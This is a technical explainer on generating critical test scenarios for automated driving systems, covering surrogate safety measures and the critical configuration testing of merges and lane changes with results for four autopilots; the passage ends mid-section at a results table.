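# Generating critical test scenarios for merges, lane changes and intersections in autonomous vehicle testing

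## What a critical test scenario is and why it has to be generated

Scenario-based testing checks automated driving systems by putting a vehicle into chosen traffic situations, usually in a simulator and sometimes on a closed track. A critical test scenario is one that leaves the vehicle little room for error, such as a gap in traffic that is barely long enough or a light that turns yellow at an awkward distance. Ordinary driving contains few such moments, so testers compute them or search for them. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* that the field turned from road mileage to chosen scenarios in 2017. Since then, an international safety standard and a UN regulation have adopted the approach.

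### A car waiting to merge

A car on a side road is about to join a main road. This car is the ego vehicle, the vehicle under test, and the software that drives it is the autopilot. Another car, the arriving vehicle, has priority and is travelling along the main road towards the point where the two routes meet. Beyond that point, the front vehicle is moving slowly in the lane that the ego vehicle is joining. The ego vehicle can wait for the arriving vehicle to pass, which is called caution, or go first, which is called progress. To go first, it needs enough room to pull in ahead of the arriving vehicle without hitting the back of the front vehicle.

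The critical zone is the stretch of the ego vehicle's route, around the merge point, where a collision with merging or crossing traffic is possible. A cautious car has to stop before this zone, and stopping no longer makes a car safe once it has entered.

The tester first fixes the road layout, meaning the lanes, the shape of the junction, and the signs and signals. The tester then sets the test case, which consists of the ego vehicle's starting position and speed and everything the vehicles around it will do. These other vehicles are often scripted, meaning that the test program moves them and they have no autopilot of their own. Running the test case produces a scenario, which *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) defines as the whole sequence of states that the ego vehicle and its surroundings pass through. The scenario depends both on the test case, which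 the tester controls, and on how the autopilot drives the ego vehicle.

A program called the oracle then checks the scenario against stated properties and passes or fails it on each. The usual property is that nothing collides, but an oracle can also check traffic rules or the time taken. Li and colleagues count a scenario as successful only if every state in it satisfies the properties and the ego vehicle reaches its destination. Without the destination condition, a car that never leaves the side road would pass every merge test.

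### From a sentence to a set of numbers

Engineers describe driving situations at three levels of detail. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, introduced the levels with the example of a car that follows a truck through a curve in the right lane of a two-lane motorway. The functional scenario is this description in words, which lets experts discuss the situation. The logical scenario replaces the words with ranges for parameters such as the lane width, the radius of the curve, and the positions of the car and truck along the lane. The ranges may have probability distributions, and conditions can link parameters. For example, "follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's. A concrete scenario has one fixed value for every parameter.

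Usage varies, but a concrete scenario in this sense is an input, much closer to a test case than to the record of a run. According to Menzel and colleagues, it becomes a test case once the tester adds the vehicle's expected behaviour. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of an industry standard for describing scenarios, adds the abstract scenario as a level between functional and logical. An abstract scenario states the intent ("an aggressive cut-in by a large vehicle") in a form that software can process.

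The simplest way to get from a logical scenario to concrete ones is a parameter sweep, which steps through the ranges and runs every combination. In the merge, for example, the arriving vehicle might start between 20 and 100 m from the merge point and drive at between 8 and 16 m/s. Steps of 10 m and 2 m/s give 9 distances and 5 speeds, so 45 concrete scenarios. Halving both steps gives 153. Adding nine values for the front vehicle's distance raises the total to 1,377, even for this very simple junction. Testers can also draw values at random or from a distribution, which limits the number of runs but leaves gaps of unpredictable size.

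A sweep can contain impossible combinations. In ASAM's example, a vehicle that drives at 5 km/h for 2 seconds covers just under 3 m, so a test case that also prescribes a different distance contradicts itself. A more serious problem is that runs at 40 m and 50 m give no direct information about 43 m, and a continuous range holds infinitely many values. Menzel and colleagues discuss systematic ways to pick representative values, including values at the edges of a range, but note that these methods provide no way to determine meaningful coverage.

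### Numbers that stand in for crash risk

Most test runs end without a collision, and a "pass" does not distinguish a near miss from an easy drive. Testers therefore compute surrogate safety measures, which are numbers used as proxies for crash risk.

Time to collision is the time left before two vehicles hit each other if both keep their current speed and direction. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark built on driving scenarios written by language models, computes it for one car following another by dividing the gap by the closing speed. If the ego vehicle drives at 15 m/s, 20 m behind a vehicle driving at 10 m/s, the closing speed is 5 m/s and the time to collision is 4 seconds. The benchmark's thresholds are 1 second for a near miss and 0.5 seconds for an unsafe event.

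Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a shared patch of road and the next one entering it. If the arriving vehicle leaves the critical zone 6.0 seconds into the run and the ego vehicle enters at 7.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. It involves no prediction, so a tester can compute it only after the encounter. Both measures are older than automated driving. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflicts at signalised intersections, credits time to collision to Hayward in 1972 and post-encroachment time to Cooper in 1984.

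Required deceleration, also known as the deceleration rate to avoid a crash, is the gentlest constant braking that prevents the collision. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, required deceleration equals the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. In the car-following example, that is 25 / 40, or about 0.6 m/s², which is light braking.

The measures can disagree. A closing speed of 20 m/s over a gap of 80 m also gives a time to collision of 4 seconds, but the required deceleration is now 2.5 m/s², four times as much. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of several dozen such measures, rates time to collision as far less valid at intersections than in car-following. If two cars on crossing routes are on course to miss each other by a metre, the time to collision is infinite because no collision is predicted, but the post-encroachment time would reveal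 the near miss.

Required deceleration is useful because testers can compare it with the braking that cars or drivers actually achieve. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used it to grade cut-ins, where another car changes lane into the space ahead of the ego vehicle. They extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and graded possible test cases as trivial, low, medium, high or infeasible according to the braking each one requires. A high-risk case requires braking that fewer than 1 in 100 recorded drivers reached, and an infeasible one requires harder braking than any of them reached. They took their tests from the low, medium and high grades. Because the upper limit is based on how people braked rather than on the physics of tyres, a car with good brakes might avoid a collision in some of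 the infeasible cases.

### Why driving more miles is a poor substitute

The obvious alternative is to let the car drive on public roads and count crashes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, which the RAND Corporation published in 2016, worked out how long that would take. Their benchmark was the American death rate of 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose that a driverless fleet is truly 20% safer. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence and 80% power, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles. The confidence level means that a fleet no safer than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of looking safer in the data. The power means that a fleet which really is 20% safer would have an 80% chance of showing it. The formula is

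n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where n is the number of miles, λ₀ the human death rate per mile, λ₁ the fleet's, and the two constants come from the normal distribution, for 95% and 80%. The difference between the rates sits squared in the denominator, which makes small improvements very expensive to prove: a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 518 years for the 11 billion. On the assumed rate, about 99 people would also die along the way.

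Fleets have grown since 2016. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo has driven 271 million driverless miles, and *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports that it adds 50 million each quarter. At that pace, driving the rest of the 11 billion miles would take about 55 years.

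Measuring safety by crashes per mile works well enough for common crashes. An independent study covered by TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Testers can also identify a bad autopilot quickly. Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware, an open-source autopilot, crashes about once every 330 miles in simulated town traffic, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. Measuring safety this way gets harder as an autopilot improves, because its failures become rarer.

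*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, fairly objects that the calculation behind the 11 billion figure ignores everything about a car except its accident-free miles. No developer puts a car on the road without earlier grounds for confidence, and road miles add to those grounds. But the post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence before it. This makes the tests before road use more important.

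Test miles also differ in what the car encounters. Li and colleagues point out that a car can follow another down a motorway for a long distance by repeating one simple policy, adding miles to its total without meeting a conflict. They would rather count the conflicts a car has met and record how each one ended.

### Two errors a test can make

A false rejection occurs when a test fails a car that had no safe option. Suppose a scripted vehicle cuts in 5 m ahead of the ego vehicle while driving 10 m/s slower. To avoid a collision by braking, the ego vehicle must decelerate at 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m/s². If it can brake at no more than 8 m/s² and has nowhere to swerve, it will crash whatever its autopilot does, so the crash is not evidence against the autopilot. Such cases are easy to produce by accident, and in some published test campaigns scripted vehicles caused most of the crashes. A test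 case is feasible if the ego vehicle has at least one safe response within its braking and acceleration limits.

In addition to feasibility, Li and colleagues want the surrounding traffic to obey the rules of the road, and they would not blame an autopilot for hitting a car that ran a stop sign. Liu and colleagues are stricter about the autopilot. In one of their track tests, a simulated car ran a red light, and the ego vehicle, which had a green light, slowed down but hit it. They concluded that a more proactive manoeuvre could have avoided the collision. Priority determines who is to blame for a crash, but whether the crash was avoidable depends on the braking and acceleration limits. Avoidability matters even when the other driver is at fault, because people do run red lights.

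A false acceptance passes a car that succeeded by luck. Li and colleagues demonstrate it on the merge, without a front vehicle. The ego vehicle starts at distance xₑ from the merge point and holds a constant speed vₑ. The arriving vehicle starts at distance xₐ and holds vₐ. The critical zone reaches a distance d to either side of the merge point, so the ego vehicle is inside it from time (xₑ − d)/vₑ until (xₑ + d)/vₑ, and the same expression with xₐ and vₐ holds for the arriving vehicle. The two can collide only if these intervals overlap, that is, if

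|xₑ/vₑ − xₐ/vₐ| ≤ d/vₑ + d/vₐ.

With equal speeds, the condition simplifies to |xₑ − xₐ| ≤ 2d. For d = 5 m, the cars miss each other whenever their distances differ by more than 10 m, even if neither reacts to the other. For example, if the ego vehicle is at 60 m and the arriving vehicle is at 75 m, both moving at 10 m/s, the ego vehicle occupies the zone from 5.5 to 6.5 seconds and the arriving vehicle from 7.0 to 8.0. The oracle reports a pass. If a tester kept the ego vehicle at 60 m and picked the arriving vehicle's distance at random between 20 and 220 m, only distances from 50 to 70 m could end in a collision, so an autopilot with its sensors switched off would pass nine tests out of ten.

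Li and colleagues propose using only test cases in which the ego vehicle fails unless it changes its speed. This rules out passes due to luck, but not passes due to excessive caution. In Liu and colleagues' 36 cut-in cases, each run three times, Autoware avoided every collision but over-reacted in 81% of the runs. An oracle that checks only for collisions would not detect these over-reactions.

The easiest way to rule out lucky passes is to make the test harder, but a test that is hard enough has no safe solution. A good critical test case is one that a car fails if it ignores the traffic, but that has at least one safe response.

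Every concrete case therefore leaves open whether the ego vehicle could have avoided a failure and how much of the untested space a pass covers. If a car merges safely ahead of an arriving vehicle 50 m away, the test does not guarantee that it will also do so at 60 m. Researchers have given coverage much less attention than generating hard cases. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at a car maker and selected 17 studies on testing end-to-end autopilots, in which a single learned system maps sensor data to driving. Sixteen of the studies generate critical scenarios. One deals with the completeness of testing, but the practitioners still lacked a way to define a coverage target.

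## A merge onto a priority road: computing the boundary and refining the sweep

The useful tests of a merge lie close to the line between gaps that are long enough and gaps that are too short. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) calculate this line for a given car and then run tests on both sides of it. They have since named the method critical configuration testing, or CCTest. They applied it to four autopilots: the open-source projects Autoware and Apollo, and the autopilots that come with the driving simulators Carla and LGSVL. All four are modular, with separate parts for perception, planning and control.

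In their merge, the side road ends at a yield sign, and the speed limit vl on the main road is 80 km/h (22.2 m/s). They shrink the critical zone to a single merge point to keep the formulas short. As in the earlier merge example, x_e and x_a are the distances of the ego vehicle and the arriving vehicle from this point, and v_e is the ego vehicle's speed. The front vehicle is a distance x_f beyond the point.

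### How hard the car can brake and accelerate

Whether a gap is long enough depends on the car. Li and colleagues describe a car by three functions:

- B(v) is the distance it needs to brake from speed v to a stop.
- AT(v, x) is the time it needs to cover the distance x while accelerating from speed v.
- AV(v, x) is the speed it has reached at the end of that distance.

Apollo, Autoware and LGSVL have explicit rules for braking and acceleration, and integrating these rules gives the functions. Apollo never brakes harder than 6 m/s². Its deceleration rises by at most 4 m/s² per second and falls by at most 2 m/s² per second. When it brakes from 15 m/s, the deceleration reaches its maximum after 1.5 seconds, by which time the car has covered 20.3 m and slowed to 10.5 m/s. The car then brakes fully for a quarter of a second, covering 2.4 m, and eases off the brakes over 3 seconds, covering another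 9 m before it stops. The total of 31.7 m matches the published value of B(15). Apollo's other published stopping distances are 6.1 m from 5 m/s, 17.3 m from 10 m/s and 50.0 m from 20 m/s.

Carla's autopilot has no such rules, so Li and colleagues measured its braking and acceleration in the simulator. For B(v), they started the car at speed v with an obstacle ahead, and moved the obstacle further away each run until the car stopped without hitting it. For the acceleration functions, they let the car accelerate on an empty road to a set speed, and raised that speed until the car needed exactly distance x to reach it.

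The functions reflect an autopilot's driving style as well as the limits of its car. Autoware accelerates at no more than 1 m/s², half of Apollo's maximum, so it takes longer to reach the merge point from the same distance and speed. The two simulators' own autopilots brake unrealistically hard. Carla's stops from 5 m/s within 0.8 m, an average deceleration of 15.6 m/s². LGSVL's stops from 20 m/s within 5 m, which requires 40 m/s², about four times the acceleration of gravity. No ordinary car can do this, and Li and colleagues concede that test results for such an autopilot are of limited value.

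### When waiting is safe and when going first is safe

Caution is possible if the ego vehicle can stop before the merge point:

B(v_e) ≤ x_e

At 10 m/s, for example, Apollo has to begin braking at least 17.3 m before the merge point.

Progress has to satisfy two conditions, one for each of the other vehicles. If the ego vehicle accelerates as hard as it can, it reaches the merge point after the time AT(v_e, x_e). Meanwhile, an arriving vehicle at the speed limit covers the distance vl·AT(v_e, x_e). The model assumes that the arriving vehicle starts to brake only at this moment, so the distance it has left must be enough for a full stop. This gives

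B(vl) + vl·AT(v_e, x_e) ≤ x_a

The ego vehicle passes the merge point at speed AV(v_e, x_e) and must be able to stop behind the front vehicle, so

B(AV(v_e, x_e)) ≤ x_f

Stronger acceleration makes the condition on x_a easier to meet and the condition on x_f harder to meet. The critical values are the smallest x_a and x_f that satisfy both conditions.

The formulas assume that the arriving vehicle drives at the speed limit and the front vehicle stands still. In traffic, both change speed all the time, and a full test case would have to list their positions at every moment. The July 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, which also supplied the definitions of a test case and a scenario, explains why the simplification is safe. An arriving vehicle that starts at x_a and always drives at the speed limit is never further from the merge point, and never slower, than one that starts at the same place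 and stays within the limit. If the ego vehicle can safely go ahead of the faster vehicle, it can also safely go ahead of the slower one. Similarly, a stationary front vehicle leaves less room than one that drives away. One test case with constant speeds, described by x_e, v_e, x_a and x_f, can therefore stand for all the others.

This reasoning holds only if the ego vehicle goes first. Suppose the ego vehicle is 17.3 m from the merge point and keeps driving at 10 m/s, so it arrives after 1.7 seconds. An arriving vehicle that starts 10 m away at the speed limit passes the merge point well before then, but one that starts 38 m away reaches it at the same time as the ego vehicle. The vehicle that starts farther away is therefore more dangerous when the ego vehicle goes second.

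The worst case also depends on other drivers keeping to the speed limit. If the arriving vehicle drove at 100 km/h and braked by Apollo's rules, it would need 87 m to stop. The critical x_a for an ego vehicle at 10 m/s would then be about 131 m, compared with about 95 m at the speed limit.

The figure of 95 m follows from Apollo's published tables. At v_e = 10 m/s, the shortest distance at which Apollo can still stop is x_e = 17.3 m. From that speed, Apollo needs 1.0 second to cover 10 m and 1.8 seconds to cover 20 m, so it needs about 1.6 seconds to cover 17.3 m. In that time the arriving vehicle, travelling at 80 km/h, covers about 35 m. It needs another 59.5 m to stop, for a total of about 95 m. At the merge point Apollo is moving at about 11.7 m/s and needs about 22 m to stop, so the critical x_f is about 22 m. Li and colleagues give 95.1 m and 21.8 m.

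The table lists the critical values in metres for all four autopilots, with x_a before the slash and x_f after it. In each case x_e equals the stopping distance B(v_e).

| Autopilot | From standstill | 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 59.5 / 0 | 84.1 / 7.6 | 95.1 / 21.8 | 103.3 / 40.1 |
| Autoware | 60.3 / 0 | 80.7 / 5.3 | 91.6 / 16.9 | 101.9 / 35.1 |
| Carla | 31.5 / 0 | 37.1 / 1.3 | 47.1 / 11.0 | 54.8 / 23.1 |
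| LGSVL | 5.6 / 0 | 9.8 / 2.0 | 10.5 / 3.1 | 10.8 / 4.2 |

With the unrealistic brakes in the LGSVL row, the method counts a gap of 10.8 m as enough at 15 m/s, although an arriving vehicle at 80 km/h covers that distance in half a second.

### Two versions of the condition on the arriving vehicle

In the July 2025 paper, the condition on the arriving vehicle no longer includes the term B(vl). It requires only AT(v_e, x_e) ≤ x_a/vl, so the ego vehicle just has to reach the merge point first. For Apollo at 10 m/s, this reduces the critical x_a from 95 m to about 36 m. A test with the arriving vehicle at 60 m therefore counts as one in which Apollo could have gone first under the new condition, but not under the old one.

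The shorter condition suits two routes that cross, because the cars separate again afterwards, but in a merge they end up in the same lane. If the arriving vehicle starts at 36 m and the ego vehicle only just reaches the merge first, the ego vehicle enters the lane at 11.7 m/s with the arriving vehicle right behind it at 22.2 m/s. The ego vehicle then has to brake for the stationary front vehicle. It avoids a collision with the arriving vehicle only if that vehicle has already slowed down, or if the test ends before the two can touch.

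The longer condition assumes that the arriving vehicle keeps its speed until the ego vehicle reaches the merge point and then brakes fully. This is stricter than necessary because it requires the arriving vehicle to stop before the merge point, although the ego vehicle has already moved on. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the term B(vl) for merges and drops it for crossings. It also adds the length of the critical zone to the distance the ego vehicle has to cover. For a merge, the longer condition better indicates whether going first was safe.

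Even then, the critical values are sufficient but not necessary for a safe merge. Below them, the ego vehicle may still merge safely if the arriving vehicle brakes early, or if the ego vehicle accelerates more gently and so needs less room behind the front vehicle.

### From the formulas to about a thousand runs

The 2024 tests follow a fixed procedure for each autopilot:

1. Choose the ego vehicle's initial speed v_e: 0, 5, 10 or 15 m/s.
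2. Place the ego vehicle at x_e = B(v_e), the last point from which it can still stop.
3. Compute the critical values of x_a and x_f.
4. Vary x_a and x_f from 0 to 320 m in steps of 40 m, and add the critical values to the grid.
5. Remove the combinations in which x_a + x_f is smaller than B(vl), because the arriving vehicle could not stop behind the front vehicle.
6. Run the remaining test cases and record the oracle's verdicts.
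7. Where the verdict changes from caution to progress between two neighbouring distances, run extra tests between them.

The last stage is interval refinement. In the published results, the smallest increments are 5 m for Apollo and Autoware and about 0.6 m for Carla and LGSVL.

Because the tests place the ego vehicle at its stopping distance, it can always wait, however short the gap, so under the model every crash in these tests was avoidable. This is a strict standard, because the model includes no reaction time, and at 15 m/s a vehicle travels 7.5 m during a half-second delay. But Apollo stopped safely in every run with the arriving vehicle 60 m away or less, so the standard is realistic at least for that autopilot.

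The oracle counts a run as progress if the ego vehicle reaches the merge point before the arriving vehicle. Its verdict is CS for safe caution, PS for safe progress, Ae for an accident in which the ego vehicle drives into the arriving vehicle, and Aa for the reverse. Other road layouts need further codes. CU and PU, followed by a rule's number, stand for caution and progress that break that rule. Blk means the ego vehicle got stuck and blocked the arriving vehicle's path, and Fsw means the autopilot's software failed.

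Refinement greatly reduces the number of test runs. A full grid in steps of 5 m has 65 × 65 = 4,225 points for each initial speed. Removing the impossible combinations leaves 4,147 for Apollo, or 16,588 across the four speeds. Apollo's merge tests took 1,002 runs, about 6% of that total. At the finer resolution used for Carla, a full grid would have about a million points, but the tests took 1,137 runs.

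Most runs in the grid test for needless waiting. An Apollo that ignored the arriving vehicle and held 10 m/s would satisfy the condition on x_a from about 98 m upward, only 3 m above the critical value. Apollo may therefore merge safely into a longer gap without having accounted for the arriving vehicle. A run at 200 m can show whether the autopilot waits despite having plenty of room.

### Apollo's results

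Apollo had the fewest crashes, eight in 1,002 runs, all from a standstill. In those runs, the arriving vehicle started 90 m away, and the front vehicle was 90 m or more beyond the merge point. Apollo waited safely when the arriving vehicle started at 85 m and merged safely when it started at 95 m. At 90 m, Apollo stood still until the arriving vehicle was at the merge point, then pulled out and hit its side. The critical values for this start are 59.5 m and 0 m, so Apollo had room to go first if it had set off at once, or it could have stayed where it was.

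With the arriving vehicle at 90 m, Apollo merged safely when the front vehicle was between 5 and 30 m beyond the merge point and waited when it was between 35 and 85 m. Apollo crashed in every test with the front vehicle farther away than that, even though the extra room made the test easier.

If an autopilot is rational, meaning that passing a test case implies passing every easier one, a few runs near the critical values provide enough coverage. For Apollo at 10 m/s, one safe merge at 95.1 m and 21.8 m would then cover every pair of longer distances, about 65% of the square that the sweep explores. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that testing only the most critical situations relies on this assumption, and argues that current AI systems cannot reliably satisfy it. Apollo, a modular autopilot, violated the assumption by crashing from a standstill although it had passed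 harder cases. The July 2025 paper classifies these crashes as failures in the transition from caution to progress, but they also fit its definition of an irrational failure.

At 5 m/s and 10 m/s Apollo had no crashes, and its behaviour came close to the theory. At 10 m/s it waited when the arriving vehicle was at 100 m and merged when it was at 105 m, compared with a critical value of 95.1 m. It also merged with the front vehicle only 5 m beyond the merge point, where the model requires 21.8 m. It could do this because the arriving vehicle slowed down when it detected the ego vehicle, so Apollo did not have to accelerate as hard as the model assumes.

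At 15 m/s the verdicts no longer came in order. With the front vehicle at 40 m, Apollo waited when the arriving vehicle was at 60 m, went first at 65 to 80 m, waited again at 85 to 155 m, and went first from 160 m on. The critical value is 103.3 m, so Apollo waited at some distances where it could have gone first, and went first at some that were too short.

The difference between the two patterns comes from the arriving vehicle, which also had an autopilot. In both patterns, the ego vehicle stopped at the edge of the main road. An arriving vehicle that started 90 m away or more had time to move sideways within its lane and drive past. One that started closer did not, so it stopped and let the ego vehicle in. The merges at 65 to 80 m therefore resulted more from the arriving vehicle's braking than from any judgement by the ego vehicle. A human driver on the main road, or a scripted vehicle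 that held its speed, might behave differently. The July 2025 paper classifies 12.7% of Apollo's merge runs as irrational over-caution.

### What refinement can miss

The same pattern exposes a weakness of interval refinement. The procedure adds tests only between neighbours with different verdicts, so it misses any change between two neighbours with the same verdict. The 40 m steps happened to include 80 m, where Apollo went first, which revealed the island of progress. With 50 m steps, the tests at 50, 100 and 150 m would very probably all have ended in caution, and the test at 200 m in progress. Refinement would then have added tests only between 150 and 200 m, found one boundary there, and missed the island at 65 to 80 m.

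Apollo's island consists of safe merges, but a sweep can miss a pocket of crashes in the same way. With a 40 m step, a pocket almost 40 m wide can fall between two grid points. A vehicle arriving at the speed limit takes 1.8 seconds to cover that distance, which is longer than Apollo needs to reach the merge point from 17.3 m away at 10 m/s.

A finer first grid makes such pockets smaller but doesn't rule them out. Ruling them out requires an assumption about the autopilot, such as that its verdict changes at most once as the gap grows. The results at 15 m/s refute this assumption for Apollo.

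### Autoware, Carla and LGSVL

The other three autopilots crashed far more often. The table gives the versions and the merge results.

| Autopilot | Runs | Ego vehicle hits arriving vehicle (Ae) | Arriving vehicle hits ego vehicle (Aa) | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 8.0 | 1,002 | 8 | 0 | 0.8% |
| Autoware.universe 1.0 | 979 | 12 | 164 | 18.0% |
| Carla 0.9.15 | 1,137 | 42 | 60 | 9.0% |
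| LGSVL 2021.3 | 1,569 | 126 | 369 | 31.5% |

From a standstill, Autoware made the same mistake as Apollo, but at a much greater distance. It waited when the arriving vehicle was 200 m away, although about 60 m is enough. At 205 m, it crashed whenever the front vehicle was at 20 m or more, because it pulled out just as the arriving vehicle reached the merge point. At 210 m, with the same front vehicle, it merged safely. Starting at 5 m/s, it never crashed, but it merged only when the arriving vehicle was at least 145 m away, about 64 m more than it needed.

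At higher speeds, Autoware entered the main road and then slowed down or stopped at the merge point, where the arriving vehicle hit it from the side or from behind. This happened at 10 m/s with the arriving vehicle 90 to 100 m away, and at 15 m/s with it 90 to 125 m away. The critical values are 91.6 m and 101.9 m respectively, so in many of these cases Autoware would have been safe if it had kept accelerating, and in the others it should have waited.

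Carla's autopilot crashed only when merging from a standstill or at 5 m/s. In those crashes the arriving vehicle was between 9 and 28 m away, below the critical values of 31.5 m and 37.1 m. Waiting was the safe choice, but the autopilot merged. At 10 and 15 m/s it also merged into gaps below the critical values, but the arriving vehicle braked in time.

LGSVL's autopilot produced the strangest results, which are hard to reconcile with any sensible estimate of the available room. From a standstill, with the front vehicle 5 m beyond the merge point, it crashed at every tested distance of the arriving vehicle, up to 320 m. The ego vehicle stopped at the edge of the main road, and even a car that had been more than 14 seconds away at the speed limit drove into it. With the front vehicle at 10 m, no test from a standstill ended in a crash. With the front vehicle at 20 m, it crashed when the arriving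 vehicle was between 10 and 39 m away.

In 593 of the 781 crashes in the merge tests, the arriving vehicle hit the ego vehicle. Under the oracle's rule, the vehicle whose front end strikes the other is at fault, so the ego vehicle would not be to blame for these crashes, about three quarters of the total. Li and colleagues still count them as defects of the tested autopilot. This is reasonable for most of them, because the ego vehicle had to give way, could have waited, and either pulled out too late or stopped in the other car's path. It is less convincing for LGSVL's crashes at 320 m, where an arriving vehicle with a working autopilot should have stopped. Those crashes are evidence of a defect in the software, but it may be in how the software approaches a stationary car rather than in how it merges.

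The percentages in the table are not crash probabilities, because refinement concentrates the runs around the change from caution to progress, where most crashes occur. For example, when Carla's autopilot started from a standstill with the front vehicle at 80 m, five of the 25 tested distances of the arriving vehicle (20%) led to a crash. All five lie between safe results at 13.8 m and 24.4 m, which is about 3% of the range from 0 to 320 m. A different refinement step would change the percentage even if the autopilot stayed the same.

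Comparing the autopilots has another problem, because each one's tests are based on its own braking and acceleration. LGSVL's critical values are based on braking that no car can achieve, and Autoware's on weak acceleration. The crash patterns are more informative than the ranking. All four autopilots failed near the switch from waiting to going, and in each case a safe response existed.

### How often random tests would find Apollo's crashes

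Li and colleagues argue that random simulation would have trouble finding such finely tuned situations. Apollo's crashes from a standstill allow a rough check of this claim. The strip of crashes lies between safe results at 85 m and 95 m, so it is at most 10 m wide. It starts at a front-vehicle distance between 85 and 90 m and continues to at least 320 m. Within the square from 0 to 320 m in both distances, the strip covers at most 2.3% of the area. If it is 5 m wide, it covers 1.1%, and a random test from a standstill hits it about once in 90 runs.

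The crashes appeared at only one of the four initial speeds. A tester who also picked the speed at random from these four would hit the strip about once in 360 runs, and would need about 1,070 runs for a 95% chance of at least one crash. Apollo's sweep took 1,002 runs, so random sampling within the same ranges would have been about as good at finding this one defect. But the sweep also locates the edges of the strip and the safe results on either side.

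Random sampling performs much worse when the merge itself must also arise by chance. In a simulated town, the ego vehicle would have to stop at a yield sign while another vehicle approached at close to the speed limit and the road beyond the merge point was clear. If two such conditions each held one time in ten, the rate would fall from one in 360 to one in 36,000. The real figure depends on the traffic in the simulation, but Li and colleagues' argument is convincing for this kind of random test. Most of the gain comes from setting up the merge deliberately, and a smaller part comes from computing the critical values.

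### Repeatability and newer tests

Each verdict in the 2024 tests reflects one way the software can behave. Autoware and Apollo can each produce different scenarios from the same test case, depending on the timing of their internal modules. Li and colleagues therefore made Autoware run its modules in strict order and switched off an option that lets Apollo run several at once. They also fixed the parameters that the Carla and LGSVL autopilots otherwise draw at random. This makes the results repeatable, but the sweep could miss a crash that happens only under different timing.

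The July 2025 paper repeats the merge crash rates for the four modular autopilots, so it adds no evidence about later releases. Li and colleagues mention the objection that commercial autopilots are built much more carefully than open-source ones, and reply that their findings agree with problems seen on real roads. The merge results cannot show whether the objection is right, because they come from four specific programs in a simulator.

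In newer merge tests, Li and colleagues studied end-to-end autopilots. They ran every test case five times because they found that the Carla simulator can give an autopilot different sensor data for the same traffic situation. One of the autopilots was InterFuser, which combines a neural network with a separate safety module and drives no faster than 5 m/s. InterFuser crashed in 64 of 65 runs when it started at 4 m/s with the arriving vehicle 7.5 m away and the front vehicle at least 40 m away. With the arriving vehicle 10 m away, it merged safely in all 65 runs. As with the modular autopilots, the failures cluster near the boundary between situations that call for caution and those that allow progress.

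InterFuser's results also include a crash between two safe neighbours. Starting from a standstill with the arriving vehicle at 15 m, it merged safely in all five runs with the front vehicle at 200 m and in all five at 280 m. At 240 m, one run in five ended in a crash. The ego vehicle had merged and stopped behind the front vehicle, and the arriving vehicle failed to stop behind the ego vehicle. A first grid with steps of 80 m could have skipped this case, and refinement would not have returned to it. A tester who did include it but ran it only once would have had an 80% chance of recording a pass.

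## The ego vehicle changes lane

A vehicle has stopped in the ego vehicle's lane on a two-lane road. The ego vehicle can wait behind it (caution) or move into the outer lane (progress). In the outer lane, the arriving vehicle approaches from behind and the front vehicle is further ahead. In their 2024 tests, Li and colleagues treat this lane change as a merge, with the merge point where the ego vehicle reaches the outer lane. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) points out that overtaking consists of two such merges, one out of the lane and one back into it. Li and colleagues' tests cover only the merge out of the lane.

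### Three conditions at constant speed

Unlike at the yield sign, the ego vehicle keeps a constant speed v_e, so the calculation needs only the braking function B, not the acceleration functions. The ego vehicle travels x_e = 13.5 m before it reaches the outer lane. The speed limit vl is again 80 km/h (22.2 m/s). The stopped vehicle is a distance x_f' ahead, the arriving vehicle is x_a behind the merge point, and the front vehicle is x_f beyond it.

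Waiting is safe if the ego vehicle can stop behind the stopped vehicle:

B(v_e) ≤ x_f'

Changing lane has to satisfy two conditions. When the ego vehicle reaches the outer lane, the arriving vehicle must still have room to stop before the merge point, and the ego vehicle must be able to stop behind the front vehicle:

vl·(x_e/v_e) + B(vl) ≤ x_a

B(v_e) ≤ x_f

At 10 m/s, the ego vehicle needs 1.35 seconds to cover 13.5 m. In that time the arriving vehicle covers 30 m, and with Apollo's brakes it needs another 59.5 m to stop, so the critical x_a is about 90 m. At 5 m/s, the move takes 2.7 seconds and the critical x_a rises to about 120 m. At 15 m/s, it takes 0.9 seconds and the critical x_a falls to about 80 m.

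The table lists the critical values in metres, with x_a before the slash and x_f after it. The LGSVL row follows from the same formulas.

| Autopilot | 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 15 m/s | 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 119.6 / 6.1 | 89.6 / 17.3 | 79.5 / 31.7 | 74.5 / 50.0 |
| Autoware | 120.4 / 4.8 | 90.3 / 14.8 | 80.3 / 29.8 | 75.3 / 49.8 |
| Carla | 91.6 / 0.8 | 61.6 / 6.8 | 51.5 / 15.8 | 46.5 / 26.0 |
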